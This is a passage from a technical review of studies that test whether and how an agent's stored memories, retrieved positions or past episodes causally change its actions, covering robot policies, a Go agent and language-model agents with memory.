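Even when changing an agent's memory changes its action, the memory may not be guiding it to the right choice. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) gave a simulated robot pairs of histories that led to exactly the same present situation. In one task, the robot had taken a block from one of two trays and had to put it back. Switching the history changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the robot headed for the right tray under both histories and every random seed in only 20 of them. In a block-swapping task, switching the history changed the action in all 24 pairs, but it only altered the arm's path slightly and never changed which tray the robot chose.

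Zhang and colleagues also replaced histories in the middle of normal runs of the first task. When they inserted a history from a run with the opposite target, each of two policies went for that other target in all 48 of its continuations. Reinserting a run's own history almost never did harm. When they made the switch early, the robot's next movements showed no clear direction, but every run later went to the target in its new history, so recording only the next action would have missed the effect.

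Two other experiments measured success rather than choices. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that keep notes in files. Blanking the notes midway lowered their success rate by 14.1 points, and substituting notes from another task lowered it by 11.5 points. In *SReWAM* (2026), a robot policy given the same observation did better with its own memory than with a cleared or swapped one, but the differences were not shown to be statistically significant.

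*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added a control that most such experiments lack. In a simulated task about remembering a colour, replacing stored records with records of a different colour switched 14.2% of 388 outcomes between success and failure. Replacing them with other records of the *same* colour switched 13.1%. Altering the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent switched 11.9%, while exact repeats switched none. The outcomes were sensitive to almost any disturbance of the memory, and the colour made no clear difference. An effect of colour would have been hard to find in this task, because the robot saw the colour again before choosing and still did little better than chance. The method can detect the use of a stored fact. A scripted program that reads stored records changed all 401 of its decisions when the fact changed and none when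 only other details did. The Minecraft experiment would need the same control, with values from another *yellow* indicator frame as well as from a green one.

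## A Go agent that looks up similar positions

The Minecraft agents search frames from their current episode. In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) instead gave an agent about 50 million positions from another program's games of Go, and trained a network to use the ones most similar to the current board. The network has to learn how to turn these positions into a decision, whereas Neural Episodic Control uses a fixed formula. Humphreys and colleagues also changed the store and the retrieved set after training, which tests the reading claim more directly than attention weights can.

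### From the board to the move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A single stone can decide whether a whole group survives, so nearly identical boards may require different moves. Humphreys and colleagues used the small 9×9 board, which still allows about $10^{38}$ games. They built the agent's store of positions from roughly 3.5 million games that a strong program had played against itself. They kept a random 15% of the positions, hoping to stop the agent from retrieving several neighbours from the same game.

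To measure similarity, the researchers first trained an ordinary network, without retrieval, on the same games. They compressed the activations of one of its inner layers to 512 numbers and used the result as the embedding, which stayed frozen from then on. The search through the store is approximate, so it quickly finds positions very close to the current one but can miss the closest.

Each neighbour comes with a record of what happened next: the following ten moves, the winner and the final board. In many of the experiments the agent retrieved ten neighbours. It combines them as follows:

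$$e_i = p(o, x_i), \qquad s = \Big[\,o,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\Big].$$

Here $o$ is a second, trainable embedding of the current board, $x_i$ is a neighbour together with its record, and $p$ is a network that compares the two. The agent concatenates the summed outputs of $p$ with $o$ to form $s$, and further layers turn $s$ into a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The formula doesn't fix how much each neighbour affects the result, so the network might learn to use one neighbour's next move, another's final board, and nothing from a third.

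The agent can play directly from these move probabilities, called the raw policy. It plays better with a tree search, which uses the network to simulate 200 continuations, explores the promising ones further and picks the move it tried most often. The agent looks up neighbours only once per search, for the current position on the board.

### Four changes to the neighbours

Humphreys and colleagues trained baseline networks of the same design with every neighbour set to zero. The networks with real neighbours predicted the expert program's moves and the winners more accurately at every network size tested. With search, they also won more games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that can play beyond strong amateur level. So neighbours help an agent that is trained with them. But because the two kinds of network have different weights, the comparison can't measure how much a trained retrieval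 network depends on its neighbours.

Changing the size of the store tests whether the retrieved positions affect the output, because the weights stay the same. Predictions improved as the store grew. When the agent could search only 1% of it, or about 500,000 positions, its predictions became worse than the baseline's. The retrieved positions must therefore affect the output, and poor ones can make predictions worse than those of an agent that never used retrieval.

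For the third change, Humphreys and colleagues added about 600,000 positions from games between their agents and Pachi, because boards from games against Pachi were further from their nearest neighbours than boards from the expert games. The store grew by only about 1%, but the win rate against Pachi rose without any retraining. This rise is the best evidence for the reading claim in these experiments, since the new games could only have affected play by being retrieved.

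Finally, they gave the agent random neighbours while it played. The table compares its win rates with those of a baseline network that plays the same way.

| Neighbours during play | Raw policy | With search |
|---|---|---|
| From the original store | slightly above the baseline | clearly above the baseline |
| From the enlarged store | higher | higher |
| Random | below the baseline | lower than with retrieved neighbours, but still above the baseline |

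Humphreys and colleagues had not expected the last result. If all of the agent's advantage came from the positions it looked up, giving it irrelevant ones should have removed that advantage.

### What had passed into the weights

They suggest that the network had amortised part of what neighbours taught it during training, and so no longer had to look it up.

If so, a screen that shows the ten retrieved positions leaves out part of the explanation. The playing network and the network that produces the embedding were both trained on the positions in the store, so a past game could influence a move without being retrieved. The neighbours and the weights could also each be sufficient to produce the move, in which case swapping the neighbours would not change it.

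The training method makes the random-neighbour test harder to interpret. Humphreys and colleagues wanted the network to cope with poor neighbours, so during training they set some neighbours to zero ("neighbour dropout") and replaced others with neighbours of unrelated positions ("neighbour randomisation"). They chose the number to change at random each time, from none to all. With ten neighbours, about one training example in eleven would have had all ten replaced. The network had therefore seen random neighbours in training, and could have learned to recognise them and rely on the board instead. Such a network might follow good neighbours closely and still play almost as well with bad ones. The test would then underestimate how much the agent normally depends on what it retrieves.

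Randomisation clearly made a difference. Without it, the raw policy played significantly worse than the baseline even with properly retrieved neighbours.

But tolerance of bad neighbours can't by itself explain the result with search. A network that ignored them perfectly would be playing from the board alone, so it could beat the baseline only by doing that better than a network trained without neighbours. Some amortisation is a natural explanation, though Humphreys and colleagues had partly trained for it with an additional loss that pushed the embedding of the current board to predict the neighbour network's output. Dropping this loss had no significant effect on win rates in their ablations, but one would have to repeat the random-neighbour test without the loss to know whether it caused the amortisation.

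It is also odd that the same weights, with random neighbours, fell below the baseline when the agent played from the raw policy. Search can correct a bad first guess by looking ahead, and Humphreys and colleagues found that enough search made up for poor neighbours even in networks trained without these measures. Perhaps training had improved the network's position evaluations more than its move proposals, but the win rates can't separate the two effects.

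A cleaner test would set all the neighbours given to the trained retrieval network to zero and compare the network with the baseline. Dropout had also exposed the network to this input during training, so any remaining advantage would have to come from its weights.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with language models that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The study fine-tuned one copy of a model with retrieved episodes in its input and another without, then tested both on types of task that neither had trained on. When both could retrieve matching expert episodes, the first succeeded 88.5% of the time and the second 67.2%. With an empty store, the first copy's advantage disappeared, so it had apparently learned only how to use episodes. This doesn't rule out amortisation in Go, because the household tasks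 were of new types and the weights had less chance to absorb anything specific to them.

### Swapped cases in later agents

Two groups ran comparable swaps in 2026 on robots that use RICL, a method of training a policy to act on retrieved demonstrations. At each step, the policy retrieves the four stored camera frames most similar to its current view and takes them as input along with the demonstrator's actions. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) replaced these frames with random ones from a store covering 25 simulated tasks, and the success rate fell from 40.0% to 26.0%. They suggest that the policy may benefit even from random demonstrations, or may be partly robust to them. As in Go, a run with no retrieved examples would help distinguish these explanations.

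Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, swapped all of a task's demonstrations for those of one other task, and the policy almost stopped working. Success fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on tasks that were not part of its RICL training, and from 87.9% to 1.7% on tasks that were. If the weights had absorbed how to do the familiar tasks, this was not enough to overcome the wrong demonstrations. The fall may have been steeper than in Liu and colleagues' test because demonstrations of one wrong task all point towards the same wrong goal, while random frames point in many directions. (The two groups also used different trained policies and partly different tasks.)

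In other agents, part of the rule for using cases is fixed again. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, mix the action from the nearest stored state with the output of a network:

$$\pi = e^{-10 d}\, \pi_{\text{nearest}} + (1 - e^{-10 d})\, \pi_{\text{network}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to that state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.05 the nearest case supplies about 61% of the mixture, and at 0.5 less than 1%. Without this mixing, the agent did no better than a random one in new environments. An engineer can therefore calculate the nearest case's direct share of any decision. But the network also reads the 19 nearest states, including that one, and its use of them is as hard to trace as in the Go agent.

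The robot policy in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned correction to a retrieved sequence of actions. With the policy frozen, success on five simulated tasks absent from training rose from 9.0% to 31.5% as the store grew. Each rise came when demonstrations of another of the five tasks were added, which links the gains to particular cases more closely than adding Pachi games does.

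Park and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to the retrieved demonstration at a single layer, in a block-pushing task. Between 20% and 80% of previously successful runs still succeeded, depending on the target angle, and some previously failed runs succeeded. They conclude that the attention plays a causal role. But each condition had only five runs, chosen because they had all succeeded or all failed, so ordinary variation between runs could produce changes in both directions. The retrieved actions also remained in the output, because the policy adds its correction to them even when the attention is blocked.

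### Testing a single move

The Go results are averages over many positions or games. They show that neighbours affect accuracy and strength, but a player can't use them to work out which of the ten positions on the screen, if any, led to a particular move.

To find out, an experimenter could take the same position and its ten neighbours and set one $e_i$ to zero, without retrieving a replacement or changing the divisor $\sqrt{N}$. The change in the move's probability would be that neighbour's leave-one-out effect on the raw policy. Because neighbours were sometimes missing throughout the network's training, the change would be unlikely to come merely from an unfamiliar input.

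Ten neighbours can be present or absent in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and each combination needs only one pass through the network after retrieval. The experimenter could try them all and see whether several neighbours would each have been enough on its own to produce the move. If the network still ranked the move first when all ten were set to zero, the board and the weights would be enough to explain it. For play with search, the experimenter would have to repeat the whole search after each change and compare how often each move was tried. A change in the neighbours affects all 200 simulations, because they start from the same $s$.

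A large effect would not show what the network had used. To find out, the experimenter could change only the neighbour's recorded winner, or only its next moves. Another useful control would be to swap in a different position that was followed by the same move, like the same-colour records in Luo and colleagues' robot experiment. If that swap changed the agent's choice as often as swapping in a neighbour with a different next move did, the screen should not suggest that the agent was copying the move.

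Scoring individual cases is harder when the outcome is a whole run by a robot. Li and colleagues drew 60 random sets of five from each task's 20 demonstrations, ran the robot ten times with each set, and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered success. In new starting scenes, the five highest-scoring demonstrations gave 66.4% success. The five most similar to the scene gave 55.7%, and five random ones gave 55.5%, so similarity did not predict which demonstrations of a task helped. But when they computed the scores separately from two halves of the starting scenes, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14, so the scores could identify a helpful group of demonstrations but could not reliably identify a single helpful one. Most of the variation between sets came from chance differences between runs, which would not affect move probabilities computed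 directly from a Go position.

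## Language-model agents that are shown their past episodes

The Go agent had to learn during training how to use the positions it retrieves. A large language model can use a past episode straight away, because the episode is text and the model has already learned to continue a text in line with what came before. Many language-model agents can therefore improve with fixed weights. A program saves a record of each task and pastes the records of similar ones into the prompt for a new task:

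$$y = \pi\big([\,x;\ M^{\text{raw}}(x);\ M^{\text{cond}}(x)\,]\big).$$

Here $x$ is the new task, $y$ is the agent's output, and the two $M$ terms are the records retrieved for $x$. *Raw* experience consists of whole trajectories, with every observation and action. *Condensed* experience consists of short lessons that a model wrote after reading trajectories, such as advice to check an exact name when search results conflict.

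A lesson drawn from past episodes is harder to trace to a particular case than a stored trajectory is. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a progression from storing trajectories, to correcting them, to extracting general rules from groups of them. An engineer who is shown such a rule can see what advice the agent received, but not which past event to inspect.

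These agents are easy to test because an experimenter can edit the prompt and run the model again. The stored episodes have not changed the model's weights. However, the model learned a great deal before it stored any episodes, so it may already know the lessons they contain.

Zhao and colleagues ran such tests on four designs. ExpeL collects successes and failures in a training phase, then gives the agent general lessons along with the most similar successful trajectories. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a compact memory of heuristics, partial solutions and code, revises it after each task, and retrieves similar past questions with their answers. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. G-Memory shares episodes and lessons among a team of agents.

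### Editing what the agent reads

Zhao and colleagues define *experience faithfulness* as the extent to which an agent's behaviour depends causally on the experience in its input. They count the experience as faithfully used if altering it changes the behaviour significantly. They edited the experience in five ways.

| Edit | Applied to | What the model then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Episodes and lessons | The heading that introduces the experience, with nothing under it |
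| Shuffle | Episodes | The same steps in random order, so that the verdict on the answer may come first |
| Irrelevant | Episodes and lessons | An episode from an unrelated task, or a platitude about art or literature |
| Corrupt | Lessons | The lesson with error markers in place of some words |
| Filler | Lessons | Strings of dots, asterisks and dollar signs |

They also removed each kind of experience completely, including its heading. The experiments covered 13 models, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since superseded even the strongest of these. The nine main benchmarks included knowledge questions, mathematics, shopping and other tasks on simulated websites, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

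### Episodes mattered more than lessons

Zhao and colleagues found that on most tasks, removing or replacing the episodes made agents do much worse, while altering the lessons had little effect. In ALFWorld, a G-Memory team running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 tasks. Emptying the team's own episodes reduced success by 6.8 percentage points, and replacing a separate set of curated episodes with irrelevant ones reduced it to 47.8%. With filler in place of the lessons, the team completed 77.6%, one task fewer. When the team ran on GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of its own episodes reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

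The same difference appeared in six Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters running ExpeL. Larger models succeeded more often but were still insensitive to edits to their lessons. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so the larger models probably also had better lessons to follow.

The episodes might have overshadowed the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which has no episodes, on four simulated websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four sites, but corrupting them or replacing them with platitudes or filler made little difference and sometimes raised success. The pattern was similar for two Gemini and two Qwen3 models.

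Much of the agent's improvement remained when the lessons in its memory were gibberish. This matters for explanations because a designer who only compared the agent with and without its memory would see the improvement and naturally credit the content of the lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that superficial features may be responsible, such as the presence of a block of text. Perhaps a heading that labels the text as relevant experience changes how the model approaches a task, whatever the text contains.

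On two sets of 100 multi-step reasoning questions, neither episodes nor lessons seemed to matter. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with ExpeL and the range across the edits.

| Questions and model | Unedited | Episodes edited | Lessons edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Musique, Qwen3-32B | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
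| Musique, Qwen3-14B | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

These differences are small, since one percentage point is one question. On Musique, the larger model did slightly worse after every edit, while the smaller one usually improved.

### Three proposed causes

The first cause Zhao and colleagues propose is that the lessons are often vague or wrong for the situation. They examined website tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent from its goal, some encouraged outdated assumptions about the site, and some led it to a conclusion too early. Distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the site, and for 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, a user asked about a refund. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, reported a total from the list, and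 failed. Without lessons, it opened an order and answered correctly.

Such cases are evidence against the idea that agents ignore their lessons. In the refund case, the agent's stated reasoning followed the lesson. But lessons could leave the success rate unchanged if they cause about as many failures as they prevent.

The second proposed cause is a bias inside the model. To measure how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, Zhao and colleagues used a method they call integrated gradients. For each attention head it computes

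$$I = A^{\top} \odot \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \right|,$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights, $L$ is the loss on the model's output, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This is close to the product of weight and gradient that ranked the two frames correctly in the Minecraft example. To save memory, they approximated it by the size of the gradient at each token's embedding, averaged over each part of the prompt. In Qwen3 models running ExpeL, the lessons scored low in every layer, the episodes scored moderately, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers.

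The scores are weak evidence that the lessons had no effect. Zhao and colleagues calculated them only for the prompt just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's first move, its effect would already appear in the record of the current attempt, and the method would attribute it to that record instead of the lesson. Blanking the lessons also raised their section's score in the early and middle layers, so a high score doesn't show that the model used the section's content.

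The third cause is the task. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model that already knows enough to answer a question gains little from past episodes, citing the flat scores in the table above. This is plausible, but an agent that knew too little and failed to use its episodes would also have flat scores. Questions about events after the model's training would help distinguish these two explanations.

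### What a steady success rate can hide

Most of Zhao and colleagues' results are success rates, which can stay level even when an agent's behaviour changes substantially. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave records of earlier bug fixes to a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent fixed 22 to 24 of 99 bugs with summaries or raw transcripts in its prompt, and 23 with no memory in the same round of runs. But the full transcript of a related fix shortened the average run from 70 turns to 50 and raised its cost-weighted token use from 452,000 to 768,000.

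Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the file and function names in each record appeared in the agent's own text and commands, excluding names it had found without memory. The agent used 27% of the names in the raw transcript of a related fix, 46% of those in a summary of that fix, and 3% of those in an unrelated summary. As they note, the count doesn't establish that the names affected the agent's fix.

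Another approach is to count gains and losses separately. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran adapted versions of ExpeL and ReasoningBank on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Average scores over eight sets of tasks barely rose, from 79.5 without memory to 80.3 with ExpeL and 81.7 with ReasoningBank. Across five memory designs, including these two, they collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. Under one ExpeL rule, for instance, a household task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the run the rule was drawn from contradicted this.

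So agents seem to follow condensed lessons at least some of the time. But the judge relied on the agents' written reasoning, which Lee and colleagues caution may not show what produced the outcome. When they reran the agent with no memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it usually solved, so some of the failures that Zhao and colleagues attribute to lessons may be ordinary variation.

### Unnatural text and redundant advice

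A lessons heading followed by a row of dollar signs is unlike anything these agents normally read. The model may treat the text as broken and fall back on its own judgement, which could hide any reliance on readable lessons. The same problem made the Go agent's tolerance of random neighbours hard to interpret. Unnatural text can also exaggerate reliance. An episode that begins with the verdict on its own answer may confuse the model, and the resulting failures would be weak evidence of how it used the original episode. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a change in behaviour caused by confusion still counts as faithful use.

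The printed examples show problems with the milder edits as well. The corrupted lesson still includes the instruction to look up an exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names, so an agent could follow it almost as before. The irrelevant episode pairs a question about someone's birthplace with searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes", so it is incoherent as well as irrelevant, and either property could hurt the agent's performance.

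A useful control would reword a lesson without changing its meaning, like the same-colour records in the robot experiment on remembering colours, because rewording alone can change a language model's answers. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) reworded questions while keeping the correct answer the same, and compared each agent's new answer with its original one. Answers changed about 20 percentage points more often after rewording than after changes to layout or order, or the addition of an irrelevant sentence. In one model they examined more closely, the first action usually stayed the same after rewording but the reasoning changed from the second step onwards, so a test that recorded only the next action could miss the effect.

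Advice can also be redundant. A competent model may look up an exact name to avoid confusion without being told to. Editing the lesson would then not change the action, even if the model had read it closely. An explanation that credited the lesson would still mislead, because the agent would have acted the same way without it.

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, the same group (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents decide during a task whether to retrieve experience. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B did so about twice per household task, and GPT-5.2 almost never did. The researchers then let two models ask as usual but returned nothing. Success fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 8 points. Six of these used ReasoningBank, where only lessons were available, so lessons may matter more when an agent asks for them. But the study had no condition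 that returned filler text, and an unanswered request is unusual input that could itself lower success.

### Similar tasks and similar outputs

Earlier work had suggested that agents follow their records closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past tasks together with their outputs. One writes code to answer questions about medical records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. As the agents stored more tasks, the retrieved tasks became more similar to the current ones, and the agents' outputs became more similar to the retrieved outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. They measured output similarity for the medical agent with a program that detects copied code. For the driving agent, their appendix defines output similarity as closeness to the correct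 path, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation. They found the pattern mainly with GPT-4o-mini, and checked the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone doesn't show copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, as at the delivery robot's junctions. Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they kept the driving agent's retrieved tasks the same but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately in most conditions. Strange input can't explain the difference, because both versions of the record were well-formed paths for the same situations. However, the experiment measured average performance, so it doesn't show how closely any one path followed its record.

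Mistakes can also spread through the store. If the agent copies a poor path and saves the result, a later drive can copy it again. An agent that saved everything succeeded on 32.5% of drives, compared with 40.5% for one with a fixed store of correct paths and 50.9% for one that saved only paths close to the correct ones. When the agent copies a mistake from a record, the mistake may therefore have come from an older record that no longer appears in the prompt.

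### Experience that has gone out of date

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built on this work with newer models and a more natural intervention. Their agents performed a task with an online service, such as a calendar, and then a second task of the same kind. Between the two, one detail of the service sometimes changed without notice. For example, the field for an event's participants might change from "attendees" to "guests", or priority 1 might become the lowest priority instead of the highest. The agents had always completed the first task themselves, so valid and outdated experience were equally realistic and differed only in that detail. This intervention is similar to replacing the delivery robot's three left turns with three right turns.

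When the service's documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Xu and colleagues also recorded the first change each agent made to the service. With outdated experience, that change always used the old meaning. This direct evidence about an action supports the reading claim much more strongly than a change in success would. Even when the tool's current definition listed the right field or value, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% of runs.

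The agents also copied procedures. When Xu and colleagues wrote the history of the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents with outdated experience checked their own result after the first change, compared with 17% when the history lacked that step.

In tasks that agents could rarely complete without earlier information, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience when the prompt contained the whole earlier conversation. The loss was still 20 to 30 points when the agent had only condensed records: its own notes, retrieved parts of them, or notes with a reusable script. These results support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that raw records have more influence than condensed ones, but not that condensed ones have almost none.

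The content of the notes may explain the difference. Between 60% and 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the old field or value, an arbitrary detail that no model could work out. Many of ExpeL's lessons are general advice that a model might follow anyway. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the filler test, and their services were small and artificial, with one change at a time. But their results fit Zhao and colleagues' first and third causes better than a general inability to use condensed text.

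## Randomising which memories are retrieved

Deleting a memory from the store can't show how its content affects the agent if the agent would never have read it. Behnam and Wang give an example from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. The question is which streaming service a user started using most recently, and the answer is Disney+. One of 458 stored messages mentions a free trial of Disney+ the month before. The system reads at most the six messages most similar to the question, and this one ranks 23rd. Behnam and Wang ran the question 90 times, deleting a random selection of messages each time. The Disney+ message never reached the model, and its estimated effect and standard error were both exactly zero. When they forced it into the model's input on six runs, the estimate was +0.70 on a score with a maximum of 1, with a standard error of 0.33.

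Zero is correct if the engineer wants to know why the system gave its original answer, because a message the model didn't read can't have been one of the reasons. But zero is misleading as an assessment of the message itself, and an engineer who relied on it might delete the message permanently or conclude that the model ignores messages of that kind.

### Retrieval and usefulness

Behnam and Wang separate the effect of having a memory $m$ in the store into two factors:

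$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the retrieved set, and $P$ is the probability that the retriever fetches the memory. $U_R$ is the change in the expected score when an experimenter forces the memory into the retrieved set instead of forcing it out. A memory that raises the score by 0.5 when the model reads it, but that the retriever fetches only one time in ten, has an overall effect of 0.05, the same as a memory that raises the score by 0.05 and that the retriever always fetches.

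Statisticians call the requirement that $P$ be above zero *positivity*. If $P$ is zero, an experimenter learns nothing about $U_R$ by adding the memory to the store and removing it, however many times they do so. $P$ must also be below 1, because the comparison needs some runs without the memory.

For a fixed store and question, an ordinary retriever always returns the same memories, so $P$ is either 0 or 1. Behnam and Wang got intermediate values by randomly dropping memories from the store, each with a probability of 0.1. This rarely causes a low-ranked memory to be retrieved. The Disney+ message would reach the top six only if at least 17 of the 22 messages above it were dropped at once, which has a probability below one in 100 million.

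### Reserving places for random memories

Their remedy is to randomise part of the retrieved set. The model still receives six memories, but the retriever chooses only four. The other two come from a chosen pool of about 32, following a shuffled schedule. With 32 memories and 90 runs, there are 180 random slots, so 20 memories appear six times and 12 appear five times. If the experimenter instead drew each memory independently with the same average frequency, about a third of the pool would appear fewer than five times.

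Ordinary logs can mislead because the retriever chooses memories to suit the question. A memory that it fetches mostly for easy questions will seem to improve the answers. A random schedule removes this link, and it also tells the experimenter the exact probability of each exposure, such as 6/90 for a memory that appears six times. The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each score by the probability of the condition that produced it, so that rare conditions count as much as common ones. In this design the probability for a given memory is the same on every run. The weights therefore cancel, leaving a difference between two averages:

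$$\hat{U}_R(m) = \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{t:\, m \in R_t} Y_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T - n_m} \sum_{t:\, m \notin R_t} Y_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the score on run $t$, $T$ is the number of runs and $n_m$ is the number that included the memory.

Five or six exposures give only a rough estimate of a memory's effect. If scores in both conditions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated effect of a memory with six exposures has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/6 + 0.25/84} \approx 0.21$. Only an estimate larger than about 0.42 would be more than two standard errors from zero.

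The design also fails for memories that the retriever always fetches. Another question asks how many babies the user's friends and family had. A message about newborn twins ranked third of 494 and filled one of the retriever's four slots on all 90 runs, so there were no runs without it. Deleting messages from the store did produce an estimate of 0.014 here. Behnam and Wang tried adding a slot that forces such memories out, but this barely improved their results overall.

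The number of runs needed grows with the size of the pool. If the same 180 random slots were spread over a whole store of 487 memories, most memories would never appear. The experimenter therefore has to choose a pool in advance. Behnam and Wang built theirs from the memories they knew the answers required, the 20 highest-ranked of the rest, and 10 random ones. Three selection rules that a working system could use found almost none of the required memories. The experiments therefore show that random exposure can measure a memory's effect, but they don't show that an engineer could identify which memories to include in the pool.

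### How often deletion tests nothing

Annotators marked 113 memories as required to answer 30 LongMemEval questions. Across all the runs in which memories were randomly removed from the store, the retriever never fetched 54% of these required memories. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with many questions about each long conversation, the figure was 67% of 359 pairs of a question and a required memory. In Mem0, a deployed memory system that returns 20 memories at a time, it was 28% of 109.

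The random changes to the LongMemEval stores left the retrieved set unchanged 52.2% of the time. This mostly follows from the design, because if each memory survives with probability 0.9, all six top-ranked memories survive with probability $0.9^6$, or about 53%. A higher deletion rate would have changed the retrieved set more often, but memories far down the ranking would still rarely have been retrieved.

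Behnam and Wang compared the two designs by how well their estimates separated required memories from the rest. They measured this with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen memory that isn't required. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On LongMemEval, random deletion from the store scored 0.54 and random exposure scored 0.66. For memories that the retriever fetched on at least 80% of runs with a thinned store, the scores were almost identical, at 0.655 and 0.658. The improvement therefore came from testing memories that deletion could not test.

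On LoCoMo, random exposure scored 0.78 when Behnam and Wang estimated each memory's effect separately for each question, but only 0.58 when they averaged over questions. Most required memories were needed for only one of about 30 questions, so averaging diluted their effect. A memory's estimated effect on some questions also didn't predict its effect on others. The 0.78 isn't a further improvement on the 0.66, because it comes from a different benchmark and a version of the design that filled all six slots at random.

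### Required memories can do harm

Even a perfect measure of causal effect might not score 1, because the annotators' labels describe something other than causal effect. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influence it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Behnam and Wang found a true and necessary memory that made the model's answers worse. The question was how many hours a user had spent on video games in total, which required adding up figures from several messages. A message about 10 hours on one game lowered the score by 0.26, because the model tended to report that figure instead of the total.

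A memory's effect also depends on what else the model reads. Across the LongMemEval questions, about 20% of answers were correct when some of the required memories were missing, and 73% when all were present. Adding one required memory may therefore have no effect until the others are present, while removing one from a complete set may make the answer wrong. Adding a single memory understates its importance here, just as removing a single memory does when a decision is overdetermined. Filling slots at random measures a memory's effect alongside partly random memories, which may differ from its effect alongside the memories the retriever chose.

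Both benchmarks test question answering, where the model replies once and its reply doesn't change what it sees next. The estimates are also average changes in score, so even the separate estimates for each question show only whether reading a memory tends to improve the answer, not whether it caused the particular answer a user received.

### Comparing answers one memory at a time

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, works with individual questions. In this method, Causal Memory Intervention, a first search proposes candidate memories. For each candidate, the model answers the question with no memory, with the candidate, and with an altered copy of it. A program scores the three answers against the correct one and computes

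$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}.$$

The agent keeps the candidate if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. On 87 questions adapted from LoCoMo, memories that supported the correct answer raised the score by 0.307 on average. Irrelevant memories lowered it by 0.009, and false ones that Srivastava planted lowered it by 0.033. The final answers scored 0.846, compared with 0.839 using ordinary similarity search and 0.429 without memory.

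Behnam and Wang object that the method needs the correct answer when selecting memories, and a deployed agent doesn't have that answer. Srivastava acknowledges that the agent also used the benchmark's labels to screen out harmful memories. The agent's record of never selecting one is therefore weak evidence for the method.

The objection matters less for explanations, because an engineer who wants to know whether a memory changed an answer can compare the answers given with and without it, and doesn't need to score either. *ConMem* (2026) also compares such pairs of answers. A judge who doesn't know which answer used the memory decides which is better, and a separate judgement establishes whether the memory was responsible.

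Srivastava's comparison with an empty memory also mixes the effect of the content with the effect of having any memory text at all. Zhao and colleagues' tests with gibberish lessons suggest that the second effect can be considerable. Behnam and Wang avoid this problem by replacing one memory with another. The stability rule rejects a memory only when a slightly altered copy scores higher. A memory that loses its whole benefit after a small alteration therefore has a large positive stability and passes. Memories that the first search doesn't propose still go untested.

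### Replaying a single decision

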